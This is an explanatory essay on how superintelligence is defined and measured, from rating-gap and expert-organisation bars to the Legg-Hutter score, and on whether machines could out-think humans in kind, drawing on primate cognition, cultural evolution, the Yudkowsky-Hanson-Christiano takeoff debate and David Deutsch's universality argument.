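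The non-profit Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Hundreds of scientists, leaders and public figures signed it, according to an Asia Times article by one of the signatories. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The accompanying text describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person taken separately or everyone working together. The first reading is more natural and makes the prohibition much broader. Under the second, the prohibition would not cover a machine far more capable than any individual unless it could also outperform everyone working together.

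### Measuring the lead in human units

Words such as "vastly" and "significantly" don't specify how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to specify this by comparing the lead with differences among people. Under its definition, a superintelligence must outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which the best humans outperform the median professional.

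Chess is a useful example because players have numerical ratings. Suppose the best player is rated 2850 and a typical professional 2500, a gap of 350 points. The bar for superintelligence in chess is twice that gap above the best player, or 3550. By the standard rating formula, the best player would score about 88 per cent against the professional, but only about one point in every 57 games against an opponent rated 3550.

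Now suppose the baseline is an ordinary player rated 1500. The gap grows to 1350 points, and the rating needed to pass rises to 5550. Top chess engines are rated above 3550 on engine rating lists but far below 5550, so they pass the test with the earlier baseline and fail it with this one. Even the pass is only approximate, because engine and human ratings are not strictly comparable. Ratings measure differences among players who face one another, and engines mostly play other engines under their own conditions.

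A rating of 5550 may be impossible to reach. Against an opponent at that level, the best human would score about one point in 5.6 million games. Since a draw is worth half a point, that means at most one draw in every 2.8 million games. If the best human can draw against perfect play more often than that, a perfect player would not count as superintelligent at chess. The problem is worse in noughts and crosses, where many people already play perfectly and no player can do better. The phrase "virtually all" allows for a few such tasks.

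The AI Futures Project avoids the 5550 bar by choosing professionals, but some professions are more selective than others. Few people can make a living at chess, so a typical professional is already close to the best. Millions of people cook for a living, and the gap between the typical cook and the best is presumably much wider. The same rule could therefore require a small lead in one field and a huge one in another. Most intellectual work also has no rating system. Readers may agree that one novelist is better than another, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a third to be better by twice as much.

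### A large organisation

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar in a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and later revised. A superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural resources, such as books and training, available in 2010. It must also take no more than about a tenth of the time. They compare the group's size to that of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

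If the group has 20,000 members, it does 200,000 person-years of work in ten years, and the machine must do better within one year. A large enough workforce of parity AGIs could supply that much labour, although the requirement sounds far beyond anything human. At 2,000 hours per person-year, the experts work 400 million hours. One copy of a parity AGI running at human speed without a break would work 8,760 hours a year, so about 46,000 copies would match the experts' hours in one year.

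Some work has steps that must be done in order, and extra copies don't speed it up. A copy running day and night works 4.4 times as many hours as a person. To do ten years of a person's consecutive thinking in one year, it would also need to think about 2.3 times as fast. That is far less than the ten-million-fold speed advantage of electronic components over neurons that Bostrom mentions, but faster thinking wouldn't shorten a flight test or a drug trial.

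Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, so a system could meet much of their standard, but not all of it, through numbers and speed. They compare the machine with the best that people can achieve, whether as a group of the ideal size or as one outstanding individual. In novel writing, for example, the machine would have to outdo the best novelist, because twenty thousand people would not write a better novel than that person.

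A machine that passed this test could still be ahead of people only in degree, because the test limits how many experts there are, how much time they have and what tools they can use. Experts who fail to solve a problem in ten years might solve it in thirty, or with better computers.

### Humanity with its tools

Genewein and colleagues chose a fixed date because human ability grows as tools improve. A chemist with a modern computer can do things that a chemist with a slide rule could not. Without a fixed date, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task, so no machine would ever count as smarter than humanity with its tools. They think that a group with 2010 technology and ten years could not build a superintelligence. There is some evidence for this, since the real AI field did not build one between 2010 and 2020, even with better chips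 every year.

The drawback of fixing the standard at 2010 is that it doesn't rise as people's tools improve. A machine could therefore outperform the 2010 experts at a task and still do worse than a present-day company whose staff use ordinary AI systems.

They also considered a definition that would keep up with people's tools, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They rejected it partly because it sets the bar higher, possibly much higher, since people working with a very capable AI may still contribute long after it has passed the experts of 2010. They also found the name misleading. Even if people could contribute no more thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile, so people would be far from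 obsolete.

Even if AI made human help obsolete, that would not show that it differed from human intelligence in kind. A person has nothing to add to a pocket calculator's long multiplication, for example, but can follow every step.

With so many bars in use, one writer's AGI can be another's superintelligence.

| Comparison group | Called AGI by | Called superintelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| People in general or the median person | Genewein and colleagues | Sanders and Casar |
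| The best person in each field | Keep the Future Human ("full" AGI) | Bostrom in 2009, if the lead is vast |
| A large organisation of experts | | Genewein and colleagues, if the system is also about ten times faster |
| Humanity with its tools | | The *Statement on Superintelligence*, on its less natural reading |

### A scale that does not depend on people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on the DeepMind report, had earlier proposed a measure of intelligence that makes no reference to people. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The Legg-Hutter score is the agent's weighted performance across every environment that a computer program could generate. One environment might be a maze, another a card game and another a simulated economy, and each pays the agent rewards for what it does. In symbols:

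Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones.

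Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. An all-rounder that earned 0.8 in each would score 0.2625. A specialist that earned 1 in the simplest, 0.2 in the next and nothing in the last would also score 0.2625. The two agents are equally intelligent by this measure, although the specialist earns nothing in the most complex environment. The score also cannot show whether one agent is smarter than another in degree or in kind, because it depends only on how much reward an agent earns and not on how it thinks.

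The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists often treat as unimportant. But a 20-bit difference would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues accept that this could matter in practice, and they do not use the score literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AGI at one point and superintelligence well above it. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of present and future human interest.

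Hutter's AIXI agent has the highest possible score. It starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it raises the weight of environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the weight of the others. It then calculates how much reward each possible plan would earn on average across the weighted environments, up to some time limit, and takes the first step of the best plan.

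Suppose AIXI faces two levers, one of which has always given a small reward. It will try the other if it expects what it might learn to add more to later rewards than it loses by trying, so it explores without a separate curiosity drive. No agent has a higher weighted average reward across all environments, though some do better in particular ones. For example, a chess program with the rules built in would beat AIXI in their first game, before AIXI had worked out how the pieces move.

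No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that generates an environment requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and which run for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Programmers can only write approximations, which improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

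AIXI shows that the scale continues above any level a person is likely to have reached. Most scientists think a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain, although the physicist Roger Penrose has questioned this. If they are right, a person is one of countless computable agents, and we have no reason to expect that evolution produced the best one.

The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence does not show how much smarter than people an agent could be. Nobody can calculate a person's score, which might be 20 per cent or 95 per cent of the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest. Even a small difference in score could matter in practice. Fairly simple environments account for almost all of the total, so an agent that surpassed people only at something as complicated as molecular biology would score hardly any higher.

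We also can't infer from an upper limit how close anything can get to it. The speed of light is far above any sprinter's pace, but nobody could have concluded from this that cars were possible. How close a real machine could get depends on engineering and on the limits set by physics and logic.

People could not compute AIXI's choices exactly with any amount of time, helpers or tools, and no machine that anyone could build could either. So although AIXI's lead over people may look like a clear difference in kind, it is not evidence that a real machine could surpass people in this way. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least when many systems work together. Besides the theory, they cite digital systems' speed, memory and ease of copying, which are all advantages in degree.

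## The view that machines could think in ways people cannot

Writers who expect a difference in kind usually start by comparing species. People and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and their brains still share a basic plan. Yet people have walked on the Moon, and no number of chimpanzees would ever get there. If a modest change to an ape's brain made that much difference, another change might produce a mind with thoughts as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a chimpanzee's.

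### The argument from chimpanzees

Bostrom attributes humans' dominant position to a few abilities that other animals' brains lack. Many animals are stronger or have sharper claws, but the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees won none. They conclude that human brains have some real advantage, even though nobody can define it precisely.

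Vinge used the example of a dog to suggest that even a thousand years of fast thinking would not close such a gap. He also noted that people can imagine the results of an action before they take it, which might explain the gap. Other animals mostly depend on natural selection to sort good solutions from bad. A person can picture a rotten branch breaking and choose another, but a species may need many generations of falls to evolve more caution. Vinge thought this ability let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and he expected machines to bring a change as large again. But the change he describes there is an advantage in degree, because machines would run the same sort of simulation much faster.

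Nothing about our place in evolution suggests that the human brain is the best possible. In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom called people "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and said we filled that niche because we got there first. The body's energy supply also limited how the brain could evolve, whereas a data centre can use as much power as its owner will pay for. The brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy but makes up only 2 per cent of its mass, according to the usual figures quoted in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012).

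Being first past a threshold doesn't show how much lies beyond it, though. The first general-purpose computers were also barely good enough, and later ones are vastly faster but can't compute anything the early ones couldn't have computed with enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human understanding is like computers in this respect.

The last part of the argument is that a designed mind could have faculties people lack, just as people have language and apes do not. *Superintelligence 5* describes one way this could happen. People have specialised brain systems for vision, so they can see at a glance that a chair is about to tip over, but in many other areas they rely on slow general reasoning. A machine might have an equally powerful system for molecules or computer code, and might see just as easily that a million-line program was about to fail.

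That would be a difference in kind only if people had no workaround. Some people cannot recognise faces, but they often identify their friends, more slowly, by hair, voice and walk. A programmer who spent a year tracing the code might likewise find the fault that the machine found at once.

### Thoughts outside human concepts

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that there are probably truths people can never know. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn to turn left at every second junction in a maze, but no amount of training will teach it to turn left at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, because it has no concept of a prime number. People are animals too, so Chomsky expects their minds to have limits of the same sort. He thinks these limits come from the same inborn structure that gives people their abilities.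 The structure that lets a child learn a human language from scattered examples would be little help with a language built on quite different principles.

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Closure varies between kinds of mind, so a monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and a person may grasp things that a monkey cannot.

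McGinn argued that people cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We observe consciousness only through introspection and neurons only through the senses, even with instruments. He thought that we build new concepts by extending what these two sources give us, and that extending either one cannot give us a concept of the link between consciousness and neurons. On his view the link is an ordinary natural fact, and a differently built mind might find it obvious.

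The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the comparison with monkeys. Electrons don't baffle a monkey, because it cannot understand questions about them, whereas people do understand the question of how a brain produces consciousness. This is a reason to doubt the comparison, but someone might understand a question and not its answer. People can also use concepts they cannot picture. Nobody can visualise a seven-dimensional cube, for example, but a student can calculate that it has 128 corners. Grasping a truth could make a machine smarter than us in kind only if we could neither imagine that truth nor express it in our notation.

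Even if Chomsky and McGinn are right about the gaps in human understanding, a machine might have the same gaps, since people design AI systems and train many of them on human writing, or it might have different ones. Cognitive closure allows for a mind that surpasses ours in kind, but it is not a reason to expect one from any particular way of building AI. The chimpanzee comparison is supposed to supply that reason by showing that a small change in a brain can make a new level of thought possible.

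### How different the brains are

Neuroscience gives some support to the claim that the change was modest. Herculano-Houzel puts the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 16 billion in people, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. The human cortex has about two and a half times as many as the chimpanzee's. She calls this "remarkable" but "not exceptional".

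Many accounts of human intelligence give a special role to the prefrontal region, which handles planning and abstract thought. Herculano-Houzel's team found that it holds the same proportion of the cortex's neurons in people as in other primates. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* proposes that the region's most distinctive feature in people is its total number of neurons.

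The genetic changes may have been small as well. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the size and structure of the human brain come mainly from extending the rapid growth of the foetal brain into early infancy, which required changes in how a few regulating genes operate. This raises a difficulty for the argument, because if a few altered regulators were enough for great intelligence, other lineages could have evolved it too. None did, which suggests either that the benefits of very large brains seldom outweigh their drawbacks or that a large brain is not enough for such intelligence.

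Other evidence suggests that size is not enough. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Only about 6 billion are in the rest of the brain, which is consistent with the idea that cortical neurons are what matter.

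Variation among people is harder to reconcile with that idea. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three sets of counts of people's cortical neurons, which ranged from 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion, and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. In each set, the highest count was at least twice the lowest. Some of the spread may be measurement error, and even the usual total of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain is disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone really knows the total, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it against criticism of the sample size and methods.

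But if the spread is even roughly right, people with half as many cortical neurons as others can still talk, read and do arithmetic. The two-and-a-half-fold difference between humans and chimpanzees is then unlikely to explain by itself why chimpanzees cannot do these things. How the human brain is organised, or what it learns, must matter too.

### What toddlers and apes can do

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations of the gap between human and ape intelligence. If people simply have more general intelligence, young children should outdo apes at every sort of task. If people are instead specialised for learning from one another, children should at first be ahead only in social tasks, then use those social skills to learn everything else from the people around them.

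The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each subject spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. In one physical task, the experimenter hid a reward under a cup and swapped the cups. In the social-learning tasks, she demonstrated how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, then gave the subject a turn. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

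| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people's special advantage is learning from others. They think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

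Children and chimpanzees tied on causality overall, but they did well on different tasks. Chimpanzees did much better at using a stick to pull in a reward, by 74 per cent to 23, though each subject had only one try. Children did better on three other tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the food. They averaged 80 per cent, and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be an advantage in reasoning about the world, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

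The children were also only two and a half, with many years of brain development ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. Human adults' lead in physical reasoning could come from schooling and language, as Herrmann and colleagues suppose, or from later brain growth.

The tests may not measure intelligence well enough to settle the matter. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. A macaque has only about 6.4 billion neurons in its whole brain, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. Yet the monkeys did about as well as the apes on most of the tests, and the macaques beat the chimpanzees at following gazes and reading intentions. None of the monkeys managed the stick task. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the social tasks may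 have been too hard, and the physical ones too easy, to separate monkeys from apes. If the physical tasks barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

Social learning and individual intelligence also seem to evolve together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, which gives them more chances to learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared the two in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found the Sumatrans better at solving problems alone. A species under pressure to learn from others may therefore evolve a brain that is better at thinking in general. This evidence best fits the view that human ancestors gained in both abilities, and that the gain in social learning was the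 larger one by early childhood.

### How culture could produce the gap

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for the importance of culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Among his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Its members copied the local Yandruwandha people in eating nardoo, a fern, but didn't know how to prepare it safely, and both leaders died. The explorers had the same brains as the Yandruwandha and every reason to think hard, but they lacked a method that many generations had worked out.

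Better learning could produce an enormous gap in what groups know. Suppose each generation of a group invents 10 useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, its stock settles at 20 techniques, because each generation then loses 10 and gains 10. At 90 per cent the stock settles at 100, and at 99 per cent it settles at 1,000. If the group loses nothing, the stock grows for ever. Doubling the number of inventors would at most double the stock, so a group that forgot half of what it knew would need 50 times as many inventors to reach 1,000 techniques. A moderate improvement in learning from others might therefore be enough to explain why people reached the Moon and chimpanzees never would.

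On this account, chimpanzees still differ from people in kind. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught signs to several of them, but none went on to learn any science. Help and time are not enough, because they can absorb so little of what people know.

If a better brain design gave humans a new level of thought, a better machine design might open up another. But if the decisive change was that people began to accumulate knowledge, as the cultural account holds, it can happen only once. An AI system trained on human writing already has language and a large part of that knowledge, so it need not make a similar jump when it reaches the human level. It may lose less of what it learns than people do, because its owner can copy it exactly, but people already accumulate knowledge.

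In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) describes the difference between chimpanzees and humans as a step from zero to one. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that improves from one generation to the next, while people have both. The first humans presumably had the potential to learn modern science, but thousands of years passed before there was any to learn. A later mind could predict the planets' motions slightly better than we do, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

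The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, gave a similar reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly, whereas people can, and our sciences of mind already cover many possible kinds of mind. The writer Ramez Naam considered an extreme case, a computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. He pointed out that we can use physics to work out how much computing it could do, and that the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars.

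Hanson and Naam show that people could know a good deal about such a mind, but knowing its limits is different from following its thoughts. An accountant can find out how much a drug company spends on research without learning any chemistry. Vinding's argument also assumes that there are no further steps like gaining language. An ape without language could not have named what it lacked, so our failure to name another such step is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

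### The exchange between Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this at length online in 2008. Yudkowsky saw human evolution as evidence that improving a mind's design can make it vastly more capable. He argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that our ancestors' brains had grown about fourfold under fairly steady selection, with no sign that further gains in ability were becoming much harder to find. Hanson put more weight on people's ability to share innovations, which let good ideas spread and outlive their inventors. He expected progress in AI to depend likewise on many innovations from many places, and thought it unlikely that one machine with a better design would get far ahead of everyone else.

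The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a third explanation in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and an ape slightly better at science would have gained almost nothing from it. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at inventing things or accumulating culture, but there was little selection for such changes until our ancestors' way of life began to reward those abilities. The gains then came very quickly by evolution's standards.

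AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities at every stage. If a simple change would make a system much better at engineering, someone is probably searching for it already. Christiano therefore expected weaker but commercially valuable versions of each important ability to appear before the strong version. He thought AI might still change the world very fast, but without a sudden leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

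In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless for building a nuclear plant because they are not general enough. The job requires mastery of many subjects that no ancestor ever faced. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, but they turned out to be capable of nuclear physics too. On this view, generality can emerge as a by-product of training for something else, and developers who measure only today's useful tasks might not anticipate it.

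The cultural evidence favours Hanson and Christiano on whether AI must repeat the leap. Burke and Wills did badly despite having modern brains, and people with such brains lived for thousands of years without physics. Yudkowsky can still say that human brains had the capacity for physics all along, while chimpanzees' brains do not.

Christiano's argument also applies to sudden jumps, but it does not settle whether a gap would eventually open between machine and human thought. No ape ever had a child whose thoughts were entirely beyond her, but after enough generations, some apes' descendants could do calculus. Machines that improved in small steps might likewise end up with thoughts that people cannot form.

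### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Yudkowsky also thinks that people overestimate how much they differ from one another in intelligence, picturing a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He draws a longer line, with mice and chimpanzees far below and the idiot and Einstein almost side by side. One version that Vinding quotes puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. On that scale, AI could end up hundreds of points higher. If this is right, a machine that matched an ordinary person would soon overtake Einstein.

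Yudkowsky's main reason is biological. A complex organ depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of both parents. Children can keep being born with working brains only if nearly everyone carries the same basic design. Einstein could have had a better version of the usual parts, but not a whole faculty that other people lacked. This supports the claim that people's brains are alike in structure, but their abilities could still differ a lot, because small differences in a mechanism can have large effects on what it does.

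Vinding's test case is chess, where human ability spans a wide range that computers took decades to cross. A beginner is rated around 300, a novice around 800, an expert at least 2000 and Magnus Carlsen, at his peak, 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. By these figures, the best human is only about 700 points below the best possible player and more than 2,500 above a beginner. Computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, by which time they had about a million times as much computing power.

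Chess may be a poor guide to the rest of the scale, however, as Vinding partly concedes. No one can do better than perfect play, but science and engineering may have no such limit close to the best human. Practice also accounts for most of the gap between beginner and champion. Carlsen was once a beginner, with much the same brain, so the 2,500 points measure learning as well as intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about people's capacity to learn.

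IQ scores cannot settle the matter either, because they only rank people. The average is 100 by definition, and a score of 145 means a person did better than all but about one in 740. It doesn't mean the person has 45 per cent more of anything. If everyone became twice as intelligent, the testers would adjust the scale and the average would still be 100. The scores therefore cannot show whether the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein is large or small compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to a person.

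People's achievements give some evidence that ability varies widely. Most people would never have discovered general relativity, however long they lived, but Einstein did it in about eight years with the same kind of brain. This suggests that fairly small differences between minds can matter a great deal, which supports Yudkowsky's case that further improvements would bring gains. But physics students now learn the theory in a few months, and many can understand and use it even though Einstein was far ahead of them at finding it. A machine that was ahead of us in the same way could make discoveries that no person would have made but that people could understand afterwards.

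Differences in intelligence among people cannot show whether there is a level above human intelligence. A survey of our ape ancestors six million years ago would have found some cleverer than others, but no one could have told from the results that their descendants would be able to do physics.

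## The view that no mind can be smarter than people in kind

David Deutsch agrees that our ancestors crossed a threshold that other apes did not, but he thinks there are no more to cross. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can, so an AGI could exceed them only in speed and memory.

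The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in the book that the obstacle would have to be either a shortage of speed and memory or something deeper. People can make up for a shortage with tools, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He thought the idea of something deeper amounted to an appeal to the supernatural. A realm that only superhuman minds could explain seemed to him no better than the myth of Persephone, in which winter comes because a goddess has gone to the underworld.

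### The jump to universality

A system is universal if it can do everything that systems of its type can do. For example, a script with one sign for each word needs a new sign whenever someone coins a word, but an alphabet of two dozen letters can spell words that nobody has invented yet. The first script would need a single change of design to gain this ability, because adding signs would never provide it.

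Computers made the same sort of jump. Times Higher Education's review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* credits Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing with discovering in the 1930s that one machine could perform any conceivable computational task, after hints from Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace a century earlier. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gives the example of washing machines, whose circuits fifty years ago could only run a washing machine. Manufacturers now use a general-purpose chip because programming one is cheaper than designing a special circuit. With enough time and extra memory, that chip could run any program that a supercomputer can.

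Deutsch thinks people made a comparable jump in understanding. In his view, a person comes to understand something by guessing an explanation and then looking for faults in it. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that even copying someone making a fire requires this, because the learner has to work out why the other person is cutting a groove in the wood and gathering dry kindling. The same process works on any subject. He adds that a mind confined to certain subjects would eventually get stuck. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that uranium could help supply the world's electricity, so a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

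If people have had this ability since prehistory, it is surprising that they used it so little. Deutsch argues that early societies valued exact copying and suppressed new ideas, so for hundreds of thousands of years people used their creativity to learn traditions and almost never to improve them.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Turing proved one form of the universality of computation, that a single machine, given the right program, could carry out any computation that any other machine of his type could. The broader form is that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process as closely as anyone likes. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. A brain is a physical object, so some program could imitate one.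 In *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he concludes that AGI must be possible.

The proof is only as secure as the physics behind it, and Deutsch himself expects a better theory to replace quantum theory one day. A more serious problem is that the proof has little bearing on understanding. It applies to the chip in a washing machine as much as to a brain, yet the chip understands nothing, because understanding depends on the program. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If so, the ape's brain is already a good enough computer and lacks only the right program. No theorem rules out another program as far above the human one as the human one is above the ape's.

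The claim that no such program exists, called the universality of explanation, is a conjecture. In his book, Deutsch says he is guessing that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, like a person. He allows that there might be separate levels of universality for attributes such as consciousness, but he knows of no plausible argument for them and tentatively assumes there are none.

When Patel asked what could falsify the claim that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that it was a philosophical theory and no experiment could prove it wrong. He defends it by arguing that opposing claims are bad explanations. Anyone can say that a puzzle is beyond human minds, so the statement is worth little without a reason. Mathematicians have given such reasons for some questions by proving them undecidable.

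This is a good standard, but it doesn't establish that people have no limits. McGinn's argument about consciousness, for example, gives a reason for a limit, based on how people form concepts. He may be wrong, but Deutsch would have to show where the argument fails. Such a limit wouldn't be supernatural, since McGinn takes the link between brain and consciousness to be an ordinary natural fact.

### Deutsch on recent AI

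Deutsch wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a meeting between him and Sam Altman on 24 September 2025. Altman asked what Deutsch would think if a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

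The choice of problem matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing what to pursue. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture would therefore not be enough, since mathematicians had already posed the problem. One of his supporters goes further in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* and claims that language models only remix their training data and never originate explanations. The limit Deutsch proposes does not depend on whether that is true of present models. If GPT-8 found a theory of quantum gravity before any physicist did, he could still regard it as a person and expect other people to learn the theory from it.

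### Finite memory and fixed brains

Critics object that human brains don't meet the conditions of the proof. Turing's universal machine has unlimited memory and will run any program, but a brain's memory is limited, and nobody can wipe it and load a different program. If Chomsky is right that human minds have an inborn structure, part of it may be impossible to change.

Deutsch replies that no real computer has unlimited memory either. He told Walker that his own computer would break down one day, but that it behaved exactly like a universal computer on any job within its limits. People can also add memory by writing things down or using a computer. As for inborn structure, any specialised part of the brain works by passing signals and changing the levels of chemicals. If someone were born without the part needed for mathematical insight, a device that produced the same signals and chemical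 changes could replace it.

The reply about memory is convincing for work that a person can divide up. A mathematician who can keep only a few ideas in mind can prove a small result, write it down and then treat it as a single idea in a larger proof. Nobody knows whether some explanations make sense only to a mind that can consider thousands of parts together. If any do, the reply would fail for them, because writing the parts down would not let a person think about them all at once.

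The reply about devices could also apply to apes. If unlimited changes to a brain count as tools, an ape with a rebuilt brain could learn physics, and the gap between apes and people would be one of degree. Deutsch rejects that conclusion because he thinks human understanding is qualitatively different. He could answer that the ape needs a new program, while people need only more hardware. But this assumes that people already have the most general program possible, which is what he is trying to show. The difficulty is plainer in a review on the website Fourmilab, which counts people's own "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools they might build to explain everything. By that standard, people understand whatever their descendants understand.

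Patel also pressed Deutsch on differences among people. Patel said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could really come to understand quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had serious brain damage. He attributed the difference to culture and interests, and compared it to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work of learning it.

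Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that genes matter a good deal. Deutsch answered that parents might respond to some trait the twins share that researchers haven't identified. This is possible, but he offered no evidence for it. His theory doesn't depend on that answer, because genes could affect how quickly people learn without putting any subject permanently out of their reach. But if every failure to learn could be due to slowness or lack of interest, it is hard to see what would count as evidence that someone cannot understand something.

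### Following the steps without understanding

A person with a rulebook and enough paper could work out a chess engine's moves by hand and beat a grandmaster without knowing why any move was good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese writes sensible replies in it by following written rules. So even if people could in principle carry out every computation in a machine's mind, they might not understand its thoughts.

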